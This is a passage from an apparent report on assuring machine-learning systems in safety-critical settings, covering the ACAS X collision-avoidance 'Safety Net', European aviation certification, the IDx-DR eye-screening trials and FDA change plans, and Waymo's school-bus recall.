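| 100 feet above | Descend | **Climb** | **Yes: descend** |
| 100 feet below | Climb | Climb | No |
| 200 feet below | Climb | Climb | No |
| 600 feet below | Clear of conflict | Clear of conflict | No |

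If another aircraft is 100 feet above, the network alone would advise the pilot to climb towards it. With the Safety Net, the software finds a stored entry for this situation and advises a descent. If the other aircraft is 200 feet below, the software finds no entry and runs the network, whose output the engineers already know is correct for that input.

This network is meant to memorise its training data, so the engineers can test it on that same data. The software rounds every encounter to a grid point, so the network never receives an input that they have not checked. Testing on training data is normally a serious mistake, because a network may have memorised answers that do not help it with new inputs.

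A worse network makes the Safety Net larger but no less accurate. If the network were wrong everywhere, the lookup table would be a copy of the original table.

### Accuracy and size

Christensen and colleagues varied the number of hidden layers from 2 to 7 and the number of nodes in each layer from 25 to 200. They trained every design five times. Networks with 3 to 5 layers of about 50 to 100 nodes worked best. Wider networks did little to reduce the typical number of errors and gave less consistent results across training runs.

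The networks also made fewer errors when they learned only which advisory was best, instead of the score of every advisory. This reduced the typical error rate of smaller networks at least tenfold. The best activation function (the rule that turns a node's input into its output) was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers suggest that ReLU suits the table's abrupt changes between advisories.

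| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Hidden layers and nodes per layer | 3 and 100 | 5 and 100 |
| Average share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

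These shares leave about 7,500 errors for the lookup tables in HCAS and 810,000 in VCAS. The VCAS figure is surprising because its typical network in the design study had a far smaller share of errors than the typical HCAS network. A few difficult networks among the nine may account for most of the errors.

Both Safety Nets are larger than the plain lists they could replace, which would store the best advisory at each point on the same grids. At one byte per point, the list would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. The paper reports that the HCAS Safety Net is almost a thousand times smaller than the 4 GiB table, and the VCAS one about 18 times smaller. The lists are a fairer comparison because the 4 GiB table belongs to ACAS X, which covers many more situations and stores scores.

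In VCAS, the Safety Net takes up more memory than the plain list mainly because each stored error uses about 280 bytes. At that size, a Safety Net saves memory only if the networks are right at more than 99.6% of points. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format of 17 bytes per error would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, less than the plain list. In HCAS, the networks alone take up more memory than the list.

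Speed is less of a concern because ACAS X updates its advice once a second, and both Safety Nets ran in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on an ordinary workstation processor. The researchers did not time them on aircraft hardware.

### Encounters between grid points

The original system interpolates between grid points, whereas the Safety Net rounds to the nearest one, and this can change the advisory. In the example above, suppose "descend" scores 8 and "clear of conflict" scores 2 when the other aircraft is 200 feet above, and they score 3 and 5 when it is 600 feet above. At 450 feet, interpolation gives about 4.9 for "descend" and 3.9 for "clear of conflict", so the original system advises a descent. The Safety Net rounds 450 feet to 600 and advises "clear of conflict". The two systems disagree everywhere between 400 and 500 feet, even though they agree at every point in the table.

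The gaps between grid points vary in size. VCAS has points every 25 feet when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, but only every 1,000 feet when they are more than 3,000 feet apart vertically. In HCAS the bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can move an aircraft that is 21,000 feet away about 1,650 feet to one side. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only the grid points and leave the space between them to future work. But elsewhere they write that they tested the system on "every possible scenario", which overstates the coverage.

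The guarantee also depends on the table being correct. If its designers misjudged how pilots respond to an advisory, the Safety Net will reproduce their mistake. In systems engineering terms, comparing the network with the table verifies the network but does not validate the table. The position data must be correct too. The study assumes that every aircraft broadcasts its position, and if a position is wrong, the Safety Net will return the table's advisory for that position, which may be wrong for the actual encounter.

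HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than the systems they imitate. For example, HCAS assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, while ACAS Xu must handle speeds from 0 to about 1,013 feet per second. The researchers estimate that a grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, roughly 10,000 times as many as for HCAS. If the networks were still wrong at 0.35% of points, each would have 4.2 million errors to store. At 13 bytes per error, the compact size estimated for HCAS, 40 lookup tables would take about 2.2 gigabytes, over four times the memory of the flight computer. A full ACAS Xu Safety Net would therefore need better networks, a more compact format or more memory.

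### Formal verification and certified regions

Formal verification can cover the space between grid points. A program either proves that a network behaves in a certain way over a whole range of inputs or finds a counterexample. In 2017, a group that included some of the designers of the ACAS X networks introduced Reluplex, the first solver of its kind built for deep neural networks, and used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One such property might be that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

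Reluplex becomes impractical for large networks. Each ReLU node either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with n such nodes has up to 2ⁿ combinations of node states. The solver can rule out many of them without examining each one, but Christensen and colleagues report that the computation it needs still grows exponentially with the size of the network. In a later comparison of verification tools for collision avoidance, no tool was both complete and able to handle large problems.

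Ten properties also cover much less than a full specification would. A network could satisfy the property about approaching aircraft and still advise a left turn where the table advises a right turn. A Safety Net rules out such disagreements, but only at the grid points.

The first Safety Net, which Damour and colleagues introduced in 2021, combined the two ideas. They divided a reduced version of the horizontal ACAS Xu problem into 304,000 boxes, each a continuous region of the input space. For each box, they tried to prove that every advisory the network could give inside it was consistent with the table. A fast but approximate tool handled most boxes, and slower solvers, including Reluplex, checked those it could not decide. If the proof failed, the box went into the lookup table.

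This version gives a stronger guarantee than the 2026 one because it leaves no gaps between points, but it covers fewer situations. Damour and colleagues fixed both aircraft's speeds and considered only the moment of closest approach, whereas HCAS covers eight different moments, up to 60 seconds before closest approach. Their networks took up 122 to 218 megabytes, while the lookup tables took up less than 0.2 megabytes. Nobody has yet covered whole regions for the larger range of encounters.

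### Systems without a complete specification

A Safety Net requires a correct answer for every input and few enough inputs to check them all. The sign detector meets neither condition, so engineers had to set a tolerable error rate instead. A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Even if engineers could examine them all, they would have no formula to determine which ones show a No Entry sign, since they use a neural network because they cannot write that formula. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) likewise acknowledges, in a paper for a September conference (EASA, 2026), that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data.

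Grids also grow quickly with the number of inputs. Adding both aircraft's speeds to HCAS, with 20 values each, would multiply the number of grid points by 400. The method therefore suits compact decision tables much better than camera images, speech or text.

### Coverage of the operating envelope

EASA asks developers to show that their test data cover the whole operating envelope, but does not prescribe a way to measure this. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method and tries it on VCAS. The method divides the range of each variable into bins and counts a combination of bins as covered if at least one simulated encounter falls into it.

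Their bins produce 55,296,000 combinations. Holding the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed and ignoring the previous advisory leaves 192,000. They then remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, or are too far apart to come into conflict in the time left. With the other aircraft in level flight and a maximum climb or descent of 3,200 feet per minute, the greatest altitude difference that matters τ seconds before closest approach is:

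h = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet

A separation of 100 feet counts as a near collision, and 1,500 feet is the edge of the envelope. With ten seconds left, the limit is about 633 feet. These exclusions leave 76,416 combinations. Earlier simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, but these covered only 2,001 combinations, or 2.6%. A very large test set can therefore miss almost all of the envelope.

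Some of the reductions are questionable. VCAS has a separate network for each previous advisory, so a combination could count as covered even if eight of the nine networks had never been tested on it. Encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart may matter too, because a wrong advisory could turn one aircraft back towards the other. As Stefani and colleagues point out, coverage doesn't show that the network's output in a tested region was right.

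Test data should also resemble the conditions expected in operation. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and rises the more they differ. They treat a value below 0.05 as strong evidence and 0.5 or more as a failure. EASA has set no thresholds, so the researchers chose their own.

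### The European approval process

EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean extended the V-model, which pairs requirements with tests, into a W-shaped process for machine learning. They added a second V, in which developers manage the data, train the model and verify what it has learned. Developers then verify the model again after converting it and installing it in the aircraft's software, because the conversion can change its behaviour.

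The extra steps are necessary partly because a standard measure of software testing does not work for neural networks. Testers of conventional programs record how much of the code their tests have run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single input to a neural network involves every neuron to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage.

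One of EASA's objectives requires a numerical limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. For large networks, the limits from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful. In a Safety Net, the difference is zero at every grid point, which engineers establish by checking instead of estimating. EASA's latest draft splits the objective into a limit set in advance and a check afterwards. According to Christensen and colleagues, the Safety Net satisfies only the second part.

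EASA is still preparing its rules. It published its first proposed regulations on AI in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal sets general requirements for AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no person present, and took comments on it until 12 August.

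The draft industry standard for learned components, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to give manufacturers an agreed way to meet such requirements. In August 2025 its committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The target date has since moved to 31 December, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page.

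The first edition covers only networks that stop learning before they enter service, which would suit a Safety Net. But it may not help ACAS X, because it excludes software at levels A and B, the two most critical. EASA will also refuse machine-learning components at those levels at first. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong advisory could lead to a catastrophe, which would normally put the software at level A. If regulators assign a collision avoidance network to level A or B, it will not initially qualify under the first edition or with EASA, even with complete evidence.

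The FAA is starting with individual projects. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how the company can show that a small network for recommending cruise altitudes complies with existing rules. The network is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendation.

It is unclear whether EASA has approved any airborne machine-learning system. The leading candidate was Daedalean's detector of nearby aircraft, a level C system. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that the company expected approval by early 2025, but by June 2025 the expected date was the end of the year (AIN, 2025). Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, suggested that a runway overrun warning system might be approved first. EASA approved such a system for Embraer's E2 airliner in July 2026, but AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved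 for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions only "predictive algorithms", which need not involve machine learning.

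## Designing an autonomous eye-screening system around the clinic

IDx-DR is a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist. No specialist looks at the images. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018, it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore. As with the airport sign detector, the developers had to accept some rate of error. Much of their design concerns who takes the photographs during the clinic visit, what happens when the photographs are blurred, and what the doctor does with the result.

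### Requirements from the mission

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina. Treatment works best before the patient notices anything wrong. Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist and computer engineer at the University of Iowa, founded the company in 2010. He told Delmendo (2020, *Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy*) that he had spent much of his training examining people with healthy eyes, while those with severe disease often arrived too late. He cited a study in which only 15% of insured patients with diabetes completed an annual eye examination.

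The goal was therefore to identify which people already visiting a primary care clinic need a specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a design that follows from conditions in such clinics.

| Condition in the clinic | Requirement | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have never photographed an eye | Existing staff can operate the system | Four hours of training |
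| Some photographs are blurred or badly framed | No diagnosis from poor images | A quality check within seconds |
| Many patients do not follow up a referral for a routine examination | An answer during the visit | Automatic analysis within seconds |
| The doctor may be uncomfortable judging a retina | A result the doctor can act on | Refer now or test again later |

The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the point of sharpest vision. If the software rejects them three times, the operator widens the pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times. The software then reports that it detected "more than mild" retinopathy, that it did not, or that the image quality was insufficient. The "more than mild" category includes macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. American guidelines recommend yearly checks for patients below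 the "more than mild" threshold and a specialist's evaluation for those above it.

According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in *IDx-DR* by the software consultancy Innolitics, the system is for adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. It accepts images from only one camera model and needs an internet connection because the analysis runs on a remote server. The FDA listed three main risks: needless referrals, missed disease, and operators failing to supply good images.

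If the images remain unreadable after eye drops, the patient must see a specialist, since the cause may be a cataract or advanced retinopathy. A specialist will also discover a false alarm, but nobody reviews a negative result. The FDA accepted this partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and later tests give further chances to find it. An immediate second test would probably add little, because if the system misses a patient's disease, it will probably keep missing it until the disease changes. In a separate study, three operators using two cameras tested 24 people ten times each, and 23 of those people got the same result every time.

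### Detectors for known lesions

The system must follow a clinician's reasoning. Separate detectors search for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), haemorrhages and exudates (fatty deposits), and another algorithm combines their outputs into a decision. Most of the detectors are neural networks that the developers trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images. The alternative is an end-to-end network, which learns its own features from whole images and their diagnoses.

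Abràmoff favours separate detectors partly because they can be inspected. His slides in *The Bidirectional Relationship between AI and Neuroscience* list explainability and unit-level testing among the benefits. An engineer can test the haemorrhage detector alone, and a reviewer can see which lesions led to a referral. The detectors' outputs are better evidence of how the system reached its decision than a language model's written reasoning would be, because the final algorithm works from those outputs. What happens inside each detector is still hard to explain.

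He also expects less racial bias. Clinicians have known these lesions for over a century, and the signs are the same in every ethnic group, so a program that looks for them is less likely to rely on other features of the eye. But a detector can make different errors in different groups even when the lesion is the same. In the 2018 trial, false alarms were more common among people under 65. Abràmoff and colleagues think the likely cause is a reflective membrane, common in younger eyes, that resembles exudates.

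Shah, Lynch and colleagues (2018) ran the main experiment on robustness, reported in *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images*. They slightly altered a few pixels in images of eyes with retinopathy to induce a wrong diagnosis. End-to-end networks were significantly more susceptible than systems with lesion detectors. A plausible explanation is that the detectors are redundant, so an alteration that fools one may not fool the others. In *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava (2021) cite this experiment and an earlier one by Lynch and Abràmoff to argue that IDx-DR avoids the "catastrophic failure" of black-box systems.

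This is fairly weak evidence for the design. Abràmoff and several of his co-authors had a stake in the company or worked for it. More importantly, someone has to construct adversarial images deliberately, and robustness to them does not establish robustness to the dirty lenses, cataracts and bad light that are much more likely in a clinic.

### The case for end-to-end networks

A designer who names the lesions in advance may leave out something useful, and experts must mark examples of each lesion. An end-to-end network needs only a diagnosis for each training image and can use any pattern that helps. *A systematic review on deep learning techniques for diabetic retinopathy classification* (2026) adds that hand-designed features often work poorly across varied datasets, while networks that learn their own features adapt better if they have enough labelled data. The criticism of hand-designed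 features applies to only part of IDx-DR, because most of its detectors are learned.

The largest test in routine use comes from India, where Google's ARDA system has screened more than 600,000 people. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, sampled images from 4,537 of them at 45 sites. ARDA identified 97.0% of severe or proliferative cases, the most advanced stages. It rated the remaining four as moderate, which still led to a referral. The sample included only images on which three ophthalmologists reached agreement, which may have excluded some of the hardest images to grade. ARDA also rejected 20.9% of the images as unsuitable for retinopathy grading, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%.

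This 97% is not comparable with the 87% that IDx-DR achieved in its 2018 trial, because the two studies used different reference standards. In the Indian study, American ophthalmologists made the reference diagnoses from the same photographs that ARDA judged. The 2018 trial used a stricter standard that could reveal disease outside the photographs. An almost identical version of IDx-DR also reached 97% in a laboratory study of the same kind as the Indian one. Shah and colleagues describe the two designs as equally accurate on ordinary images.

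Performance on new data seems to depend heavily on the particular system. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* (2026) trained classifiers on top of four existing image networks, using one dataset, and tested them on another. One network's area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell by 0.07 to 0.915, while two others fell much further, to 0.745 and 0.697. Lee, Blazes and colleagues (2021) tested seven screening algorithms from five companies on images from US veterans, and Nodell (2021) reported uneven results in *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently*. A clinic would learn more from testing a product on its own patients than from knowing which design it uses.

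### The 2018 pivotal trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites between January and July 2017 for a pivotal trial, the main study that a manufacturer submits for approval. The manufacturer paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

After the AI test, certified photographers took images of each patient's eyes that covered more than twice the area of those used by the AI, as well as scans that measure retinal thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the wider images without seeing the AI's result. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears.

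| Measure | Rate the trial had to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Patients with usable images | none set | 80% | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

The paper presents 85% sensitivity as a threshold that the system exceeded, but the statistical test was against 75%. The confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity is above 85%. The specificity result is stronger because its whole confidence interval is above the target.

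The system identified 173 of 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of 621 without it. It identified all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy. In earlier studies using the same grading standard, ophthalmologists examining patients directly found between 33% and 73% of cases.

The main results leave out 73 of the 892 people who completed the procedures. Forty of them had no grade from the reading centre. In the worst case, where the researchers assumed the AI was wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, which still ruled out the minimum rates. The FDA summary gives the same percentages, but for a different calculation that has 35 missing grades and assumes all 35 people had the disease.

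The other 33 had no usable AI images, and 10 of them had the disease. The clinic should refer such patients to a specialist. If these 33 count as referrals, the system would have referred 183 of the 208 people with the disease (88%) and cleared 556 of the 644 without it (86%).

Black participants made up 28% of the people in the main results but 47% of those left out. The paper reports no significant racial difference between the groups, though in a simple comparison of these two shares, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand trials. The reading centre, not the AI, made many of the exclusions. Even so, a system that is equally accurate across racial groups when images are readable may still give patients in some groups a result less often.

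### How prevalence changes the errors

A clinic cannot predict its number of errors from sensitivity and specificity alone. It also needs the prevalence, the share of its patients who have the disease:

missed cases = patients × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)

needless referrals = patients × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting people with high blood sugar to obtain enough cases. Of these 319 people, 101 (32%) had the disease, compared with 97 (19%) of the other 500. The table applies the trial's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients at each of these rates and at 5%, the rate in a hypothetical clinic.

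| Prevalence | Missed cases | Needless referrals | Share of referred patients who have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 88 | 33% |
| 19% | 24 | 75 | 69% |
| 32% | 41 | 63 | 82% |

At the hypothetical clinic, two out of three referrals are unnecessary even though the software is the same, which would waste specialists' time where they are scarce. The FDA summary's figure of 73% for correct referrals therefore applies only to a population like the trial's. Severe disease was rarer still in the Indian sample, at 3.7%, so only about half of ARDA's severe ratings were right despite a specificity of 96.4%. The table also assumes that sensitivity stays constant, which is doubtful if cases in a low-risk clinic are milder.

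### Google's system in Thai clinics

Google tested its own system in Thailand with much less control over the setting. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. Under the existing procedure, a nurse assessed each photograph and sent it to an ophthalmologist. The researchers found that nurses varied in how well they could judge the images. The ophthalmologist's answer could take up to ten weeks, while the AI was supposed to give one within ten minutes.

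The system's developers had trained it on high-quality images, and it rejected any image below a set standard. According to *A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach*, nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

The checklist's conclusion that the system reduced the quality of care goes further than the evidence, because observation and interviews cannot show whether patients did worse than they would have with a ten-week wait. Rejecting bad images is not a mistake in itself. IDx-DR also rejects them, and in the American trial more than a third of patients needed more than one attempt. The American operators had a fixed routine of retakes and eye drops, but a nurse with dozens of patients an hour has little time for either. Google could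 have lowered the quality standard, but the system might then have missed disease in murky images. The operating envelope should have included lighting, patients per hour and connection speed.

In a later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), the AI gave 7,651 patients an immediate result, and retina specialists then checked every image. The AI was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, including people with unreadable images or poor eyesight.

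### Later trials and routine use

Randomised trials have since tested whether autonomous screening improves care. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) reports that in the ACCESS trial, an autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. This is good evidence that autonomous screening can reach people who skip eye examinations, though completing a test does not by itself preserve sight. The FDA's 2018 authorisation did not cover children. Another trial, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (2023), found that LumineticsCore made specialist clinics more productive.

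The desktop camera is too expensive and bulky for some clinics. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) therefore adapted the software to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye. They tested it on 626 people. Per patient, sensitivity was 81.5% and specificity 82.2%. The system missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease. Expert readers who saw the same images missed those 14 and nine more, mainly because the damage lay outside the picture. According to the researchers, none of the 14 needed immediate treatment.

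In the trial, the software's measured sensitivity also depended on the reference standard. Per eye, it was 97.3% against experts' readings of the handheld images, but 79.6% against wide images and scans.

Abràmoff and colleagues defend the handheld version's lower sensitivity by counting the cases found across the population, which depends on how many people take the test as well as on its sensitivity. The desktop camera has a sensitivity of 87.2% and the handheld version 81.5%, so the handheld version finds more disease overall if it tests at least 7% more people with the disease. The argument is reasonable for people who would otherwise go untested. But a missed patient may be worse off than an untested one, because a negative result might persuade them to skip an eye examination. The argument also relies on wider adoption, which the trial did not measure.

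Estimates of use in the United States vary. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use its system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026). Brant and colleagues cite only 3,440 uses of the billing code for all such AI systems from 2019 to 2023, in a database of 107 million patients. Some screenings may not have been billed or may not be in the database.

Competing systems include EyeArt, which detected 95.7% of referable cases in 30,405 English screening episodes, and AEYE-DS. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three pivotal studies of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients. Brant and colleagues believed theirs was the first large study of any approved eye AI's accuracy after deployment, and they urged other companies to publish the same kind of data.

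### Approving changes in advance

The 2018 trial tested one locked version of IDx-DR. The company also gave the FDA a protocol stating how large a change would require a new submission, and it has since made at least two new submissions. 510k Database's *K203629 IDx-DR* records one that the FDA cleared in June 2021 after a 181-day review. The FDA cleared version 2.3 a year later, after a 269-day review, according to 510k Database.

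A predetermined change control plan could avoid some of these reviews. The manufacturer specifies future changes when it submits the device, and the FDA approves them together with the device. Neither clearance included such a plan. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over these plans in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. The guidance asks for three parts:

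1. A description of each planned change, specific enough to test. The device must keep its intended use.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against criteria fixed in advance, and releasing the update to users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

Under the plan, the manufacturer may release an update without a new submission only if the update meets the criteria.

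Suppose Digital Diagnostics planned to retrain its haemorrhage detector. The criteria might require the whole system's sensitivity and specificity to stay within 2 percentage points of their present values, on images that the developers had never used. To estimate a sensitivity of 87% to within 2 points at 95% confidence, the company would need:

n = 1.96² × 0.87 × 0.13 / 0.02² ≈ 1,086 patients with the disease

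At a prevalence of 19%, that means screening about 5,700 people. The 2018 trial had 198 patients with the disease. Running both versions on the same images would reduce the number of people needed, because the two versions would agree about most patients.

This cost tempts companies to reuse old test data. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* records that Digital Diagnostics tested version 2.3 on data from the 2018 trial and obtained a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%. These figures are reassuring about the patients of 2017, but they cannot show how the software performs on a newer population. If developers test many versions on the same images, they may also choose one that suits those images by chance. A plan can limit this by requiring new data for each update.

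Small losses can also add up. If each version is allowed to be 1 point less sensitive than the last, five updates could lose 5 points without breaking the rule, so every new version should be compared with the one the FDA originally reviewed. Brant and colleagues warn that an update meant to improve a model can make it worse, and a software update did introduce a fault into Waymo's robotaxis. Outsiders may have trouble checking for such losses. The public summary of version 2.3 does not describe the data used to develop it, and a doctor who receives only "detected" or "not detected" is unlikely to notice a gradual decline.

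Stricter plans are safer but less useful. The handheld version would have failed a rule against any loss of sensitivity, even though its developers argue that it would find more disease overall. Whether to miss more cases per patient tested in order to test more patients is a judgement about the mission, and the FDA would find it hard to make before seeing any results from the new camera.

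## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars. In the autumn of 2025, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. A software update had made two of the cars' requirements conflict. Waymo corrected this within two months, but violations continued. At least one happened after a remote worker gave a car a wrong answer. Waymo's cars have still had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

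### How Waymo approves a release

The FDA can approve planned changes to a medical device in advance, but Waymo decides for itself whether each new version of its driving software is ready. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that society would accept the risk that remains. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company uses a safety case to argue that its service is safe. The paper takes its definition of a safety case from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, which requires the argument to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. Waymo's safety case covers the whole taxi service, including its dispatchers and remote assistants. The company calls the paper "a methods paper, not a results paper", and it describes the structure of the argument without presenting the evidence.

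*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists twelve criteria for approving a software release. Several concern crashes. Waymo predicts how many collisions the new version will have per million miles, at each level of severity, and compares the result with the rate for human drivers. It also simulates conflicts that other road users cause and compares the software's performance with that of a modeled attentive, unimpaired driver. Other criteria cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, pedestrians and cyclists, unresolved bugs, and monitoring after release.

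Two of the criteria can conflict. "Impeded progress" limits how much the cars stop improperly or delay other vehicles. "Rules of the road compliance" requires Waymo to turn traffic laws into testable requirements, reach minimum scores in specified groups of scenarios, and meet target rates for the behaviours it considers most important. A car that waits too readily does badly on impeded progress, but making it too ready to move may cause it to break the law.

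The expert responsible for each method reports on the new version, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and the company's Safety Board decides. The board can also restrict the conditions in which the new version drives, release it to the fleet gradually, or cap its mileage. No criterion automatically outranks another. Waymo weighs all twelve by judgement because it cannot yet combine risks from such different sources into one number.

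Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets because, they argue, industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, so outsiders cannot tell how close a release came to failing. Safety cases are also prone to confirmation bias, as Leveson has warned. To reduce this bias, Waymo assigned the writing to a team separate from the people who devised and ran the methods, and had another reviewer check the case, but all of them work for Waymo.

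### A conflict between two requirements

Waymo explained the school-bus failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the U.S. vehicle safety regulator. According to the report, the cars had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. They were also supposed to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, a folding stop sign on the bus's side.

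The two requirements did not cause this problem until the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's signals were still active.

Waymo described only the general mechanism, but a hypothetical case shows how this could happen. A bus stops to pick up children, and a car stops in front of it. The old software predicts that the bus will stay where it is, so the car isn't blocking it and can satisfy both requirements by waiting. The new software predicts that the bus is about to pull out into the space the car occupies. Waiting now seems to hold up the bus, so the car moves off and passes the children.

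This could happen without any component breaking. In terms of the STPA hazard analysis described earlier, the control action that kept the car stopped ended too soon. The new prediction method may have been better in most traffic. Engineers could have tested each requirement alone and found nothing wrong, because the failure appeared only when both applied to the same bus. To catch it, a regression test, which checks that an update has not damaged something that used to work, would have needed to run the complete software in that situation. Either Waymo had no such test, or its test did not reproduce the conditions that triggered the failure.

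| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm retracts |
| 25 September | First of 12 traffic citations that Waymo links to the defect |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events, find the cause and write a correction |
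| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release the correction early, as a hotfix |
| 5–17 November | The hotfix reaches all affected cars |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The recall was a legal formality in that every car already had the new software. Waymo reported no collisions related to the defect.

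After the hotfix, the car no longer puts moving out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo could have started with a prohibition of the kind Fasano and Silva recommend, enforced by separate software. A rule against passing any bus with active signals would have made the faulty prediction harmless. However, the car would still need to recognise the signals and have a way to proceed if a police officer waved it on or the bus broke down with its arm out.

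As far as the public record shows, Waymo's gradual rollout did not expose the problem, since the first known event came after the broad deployment. Problems that arise only in rare situations are hard to catch this way. For example, if a defect makes cars illegally pass 1 in 100 stopped school buses, and the first cars to receive the update meet 50 stopped buses, there is about a 60% chance that the defect will not appear.

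Waymo decided on the hotfix 38 days after the first known event and finished installing it 56 days after that event. The fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so it probably drove around 16 million miles on the defective release.

### The dispute with Austin's schools

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report from Atlanta. On 22 September, a Waymo car there had stopped for a school bus, then driven around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. It is unclear whether this is the same event as the first known one in Waymo's chronology, which describes a car slowing to 5 mph in an unnamed city.

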